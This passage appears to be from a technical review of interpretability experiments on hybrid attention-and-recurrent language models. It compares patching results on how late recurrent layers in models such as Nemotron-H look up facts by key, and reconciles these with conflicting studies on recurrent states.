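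Nemotron 3 Nano can perform the lookup twice, at attention layers 33 and 42. The key's effect falls at layer 33, rises again, and falls at layer 42. Layer 37, a recurrent layer between them, supplies part of the key for the second lookup. To isolate layer 37's contribution, Kale and colleagues first suppressed the key before layer 33. Replacing layer 37's output then removed 64% of the lookup that remained at layer 42, while replacing the output of another nearby recurrent layer removed none.

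Cooper and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for alternating the two kinds of layer. In one of their tasks, the model looks up an item in a list, then uses it to find a cell in a table much further on. If attention is restricted to a limited window, the most efficient solution is for one attention layer to find the item, a recurrent layer to carry it across the intervening tokens, and a second attention layer to read the table. In Nemotron-H, by contrast, the recurrent layers pass information up through the layers at a single token. The proof also doesn't show that a hybrid with unlimited attention has to use its recurrent layers this way.

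### Looking up a fact after the last attention layer

In the cases so far, the recurrent layers have only helped attention find something. Kale and colleagues also tested whether recurrent layers can retrieve a fact themselves. They used the recurrent layers after a model's last attention layer, since these have no later attention layer to pass a key to.

The test question is again where Alice's ball is, and Alice is in the garden. At the final token, they replaced the states of the last recurrent layers with states from another prompt, which has the same people and places but a question about Carol's cup. Everything else, including the convolution histories, came from the test prompt. The other prompt had two versions, one with Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and one with their locations swapped. If the late layers look up Alice in their own states, the swapped version should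 make "kitchen" more likely.

"Kitchen" gained on both "garden" and "hall", the answer to the cup question, in four of the seven hybrids they tested.

| Model | Recurrent layers after the last attention layer | Factor for the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | 2.7 |
| Granite 4.0-H Small | 4 | 1.7 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 | 1.3 |
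| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | 1.0 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | 1.0 |

Two controls support this. When Alice was not among the people who changed places, the factor in Nemotron-H was only 1.06, so the effect depends on the fact needed to answer the question. The second control rearranged the lines so that the key and the position in the prompt indicated different places. The effect favoured the place indicated by the key, by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H and 1.4 in Granite. The late layers therefore look up the fact by its key.

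It's unclear why only some models do this. RecurrentGemma, which doesn't show the effect, has no matrix state to search, but the other two models without the effect use Mamba-2, as do the four models with it. NVIDIA made Nemotron Nano 9B v2 by shrinking the 12B v2, yet the smaller model shows the effect and the larger one doesn't. The effect also depends on the type of fact. In Nemotron-H, it almost vanished when room numbers replaced places, even when the tokeniser represented each number with a single token.

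#### Small changes in odds rarely change the answer

Changing the odds by a factor of 2.7 usually leaves the answer the same. Suppose a model gives "garden" a probability of 90% and "kitchen" 5%, odds of 18 to 1. Multiplying the odds of "kitchen" by 2.7 reduces the lead to about 7 to 1, and the model still answers "garden". In Nemotron-H, exchanging Alice's and Bob's places in the late states lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. The effect was larger when Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token. The place from the exchanged state then replaced the test prompt's own answer as the top-ranked answer in 22% more of the stories.

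Removal tests also indicate that the late layers contribute little to accuracy, but how far accuracy drops depends heavily on the removal method. When Kale and colleagues replaced the output of Nemotron-H's last five recurrent layers at the final token with average values, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.3%. When they used zeros instead, it fell to 50.7%. Zeros probably cause most of the larger drop by disrupting later layers. A removal test can therefore exaggerate a component's importance as well as miss it.

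### Do these results conflict with the empty states?

Afendulev and colleagues found that hybrids retrieve nothing when they keep only their recurrent states from a context. This result seems to contradict both studies, but the experiments differ in when they take the state, which layers they change and what they measure.

| Experiment | State taken | Change | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
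| Afendulev and colleagues, cache erased | Before the question | Only the recurrent states remain | Exact answer | 0% to 2% correct |
| Afendulev and colleagues, stores crossed | Before the question | All recurrent states come from another context | Value in the answer | Value follows the cache |
| Zeng and colleagues | After the question | States of three layers come from another prompt | First-ranked word | 99% redirected |
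| Kale and colleagues | After a different question | States after the last attention layer come from another prompt | Odds between two places | 1.3 to 2.7 times higher in four of seven hybrids |

Timing resolves the conflict with Zeng and colleagues' findings. The state that redirects the answer contains the key from the question, and the Address block can still pick up that key after an earlier erasure. In both studies, the value comes from the cache.

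Timing doesn't explain the conflict with Kale and colleagues. Their replacement states came from a prompt with a question about Carol's cup, so the information about Alice must have entered while the model was reading the facts. The two studies differ mainly in which layers they altered and what they measured. Kale and colleagues changed only the last few recurrent layers, so the rest of the model could still compute a normal query for them. Afendulev and colleagues erased the entire cache, so every attention layer lost the context. The late recurrent layers may then have received a poor query, even if their states held the right fact.

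Qwen3.5 and most of the other models scored zero, which is also lower than random guessing would produce. The lists had 4 to 10 items, so a model that named one at random would be right 10% to 25% of the time. The models that scored zero can therefore rarely have named any item from the list. Exact accuracy can't show whether a state slightly favours the right item over the others, which is the kind of preference Kale and colleagues measured.

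The two studies agree that when both stores are present, the answer usually follows what attention retrieves. But *DASC* found that for harder searches, erasing part of the state lowered accuracy even with the full cache.

Differences between the models could explain the rest of the disagreement. No model appears in both Afendulev and colleagues' tests and Kale and colleagues' late-layer test. Qwen3.5 has no recurrent layers after its last attention layer, and Falcon-H1 has attention in every block, so neither family could show the effect in the form that Kale and colleagues tested. The best next experiment would exchange only the states of Nemotron-H's last five recurrent layers, taken before the question, and measure both accuracy and the odds between items in the context. A clear shift in the odds with little change in accuracy would confirm that the two studies disagree mainly because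 they measured different things.
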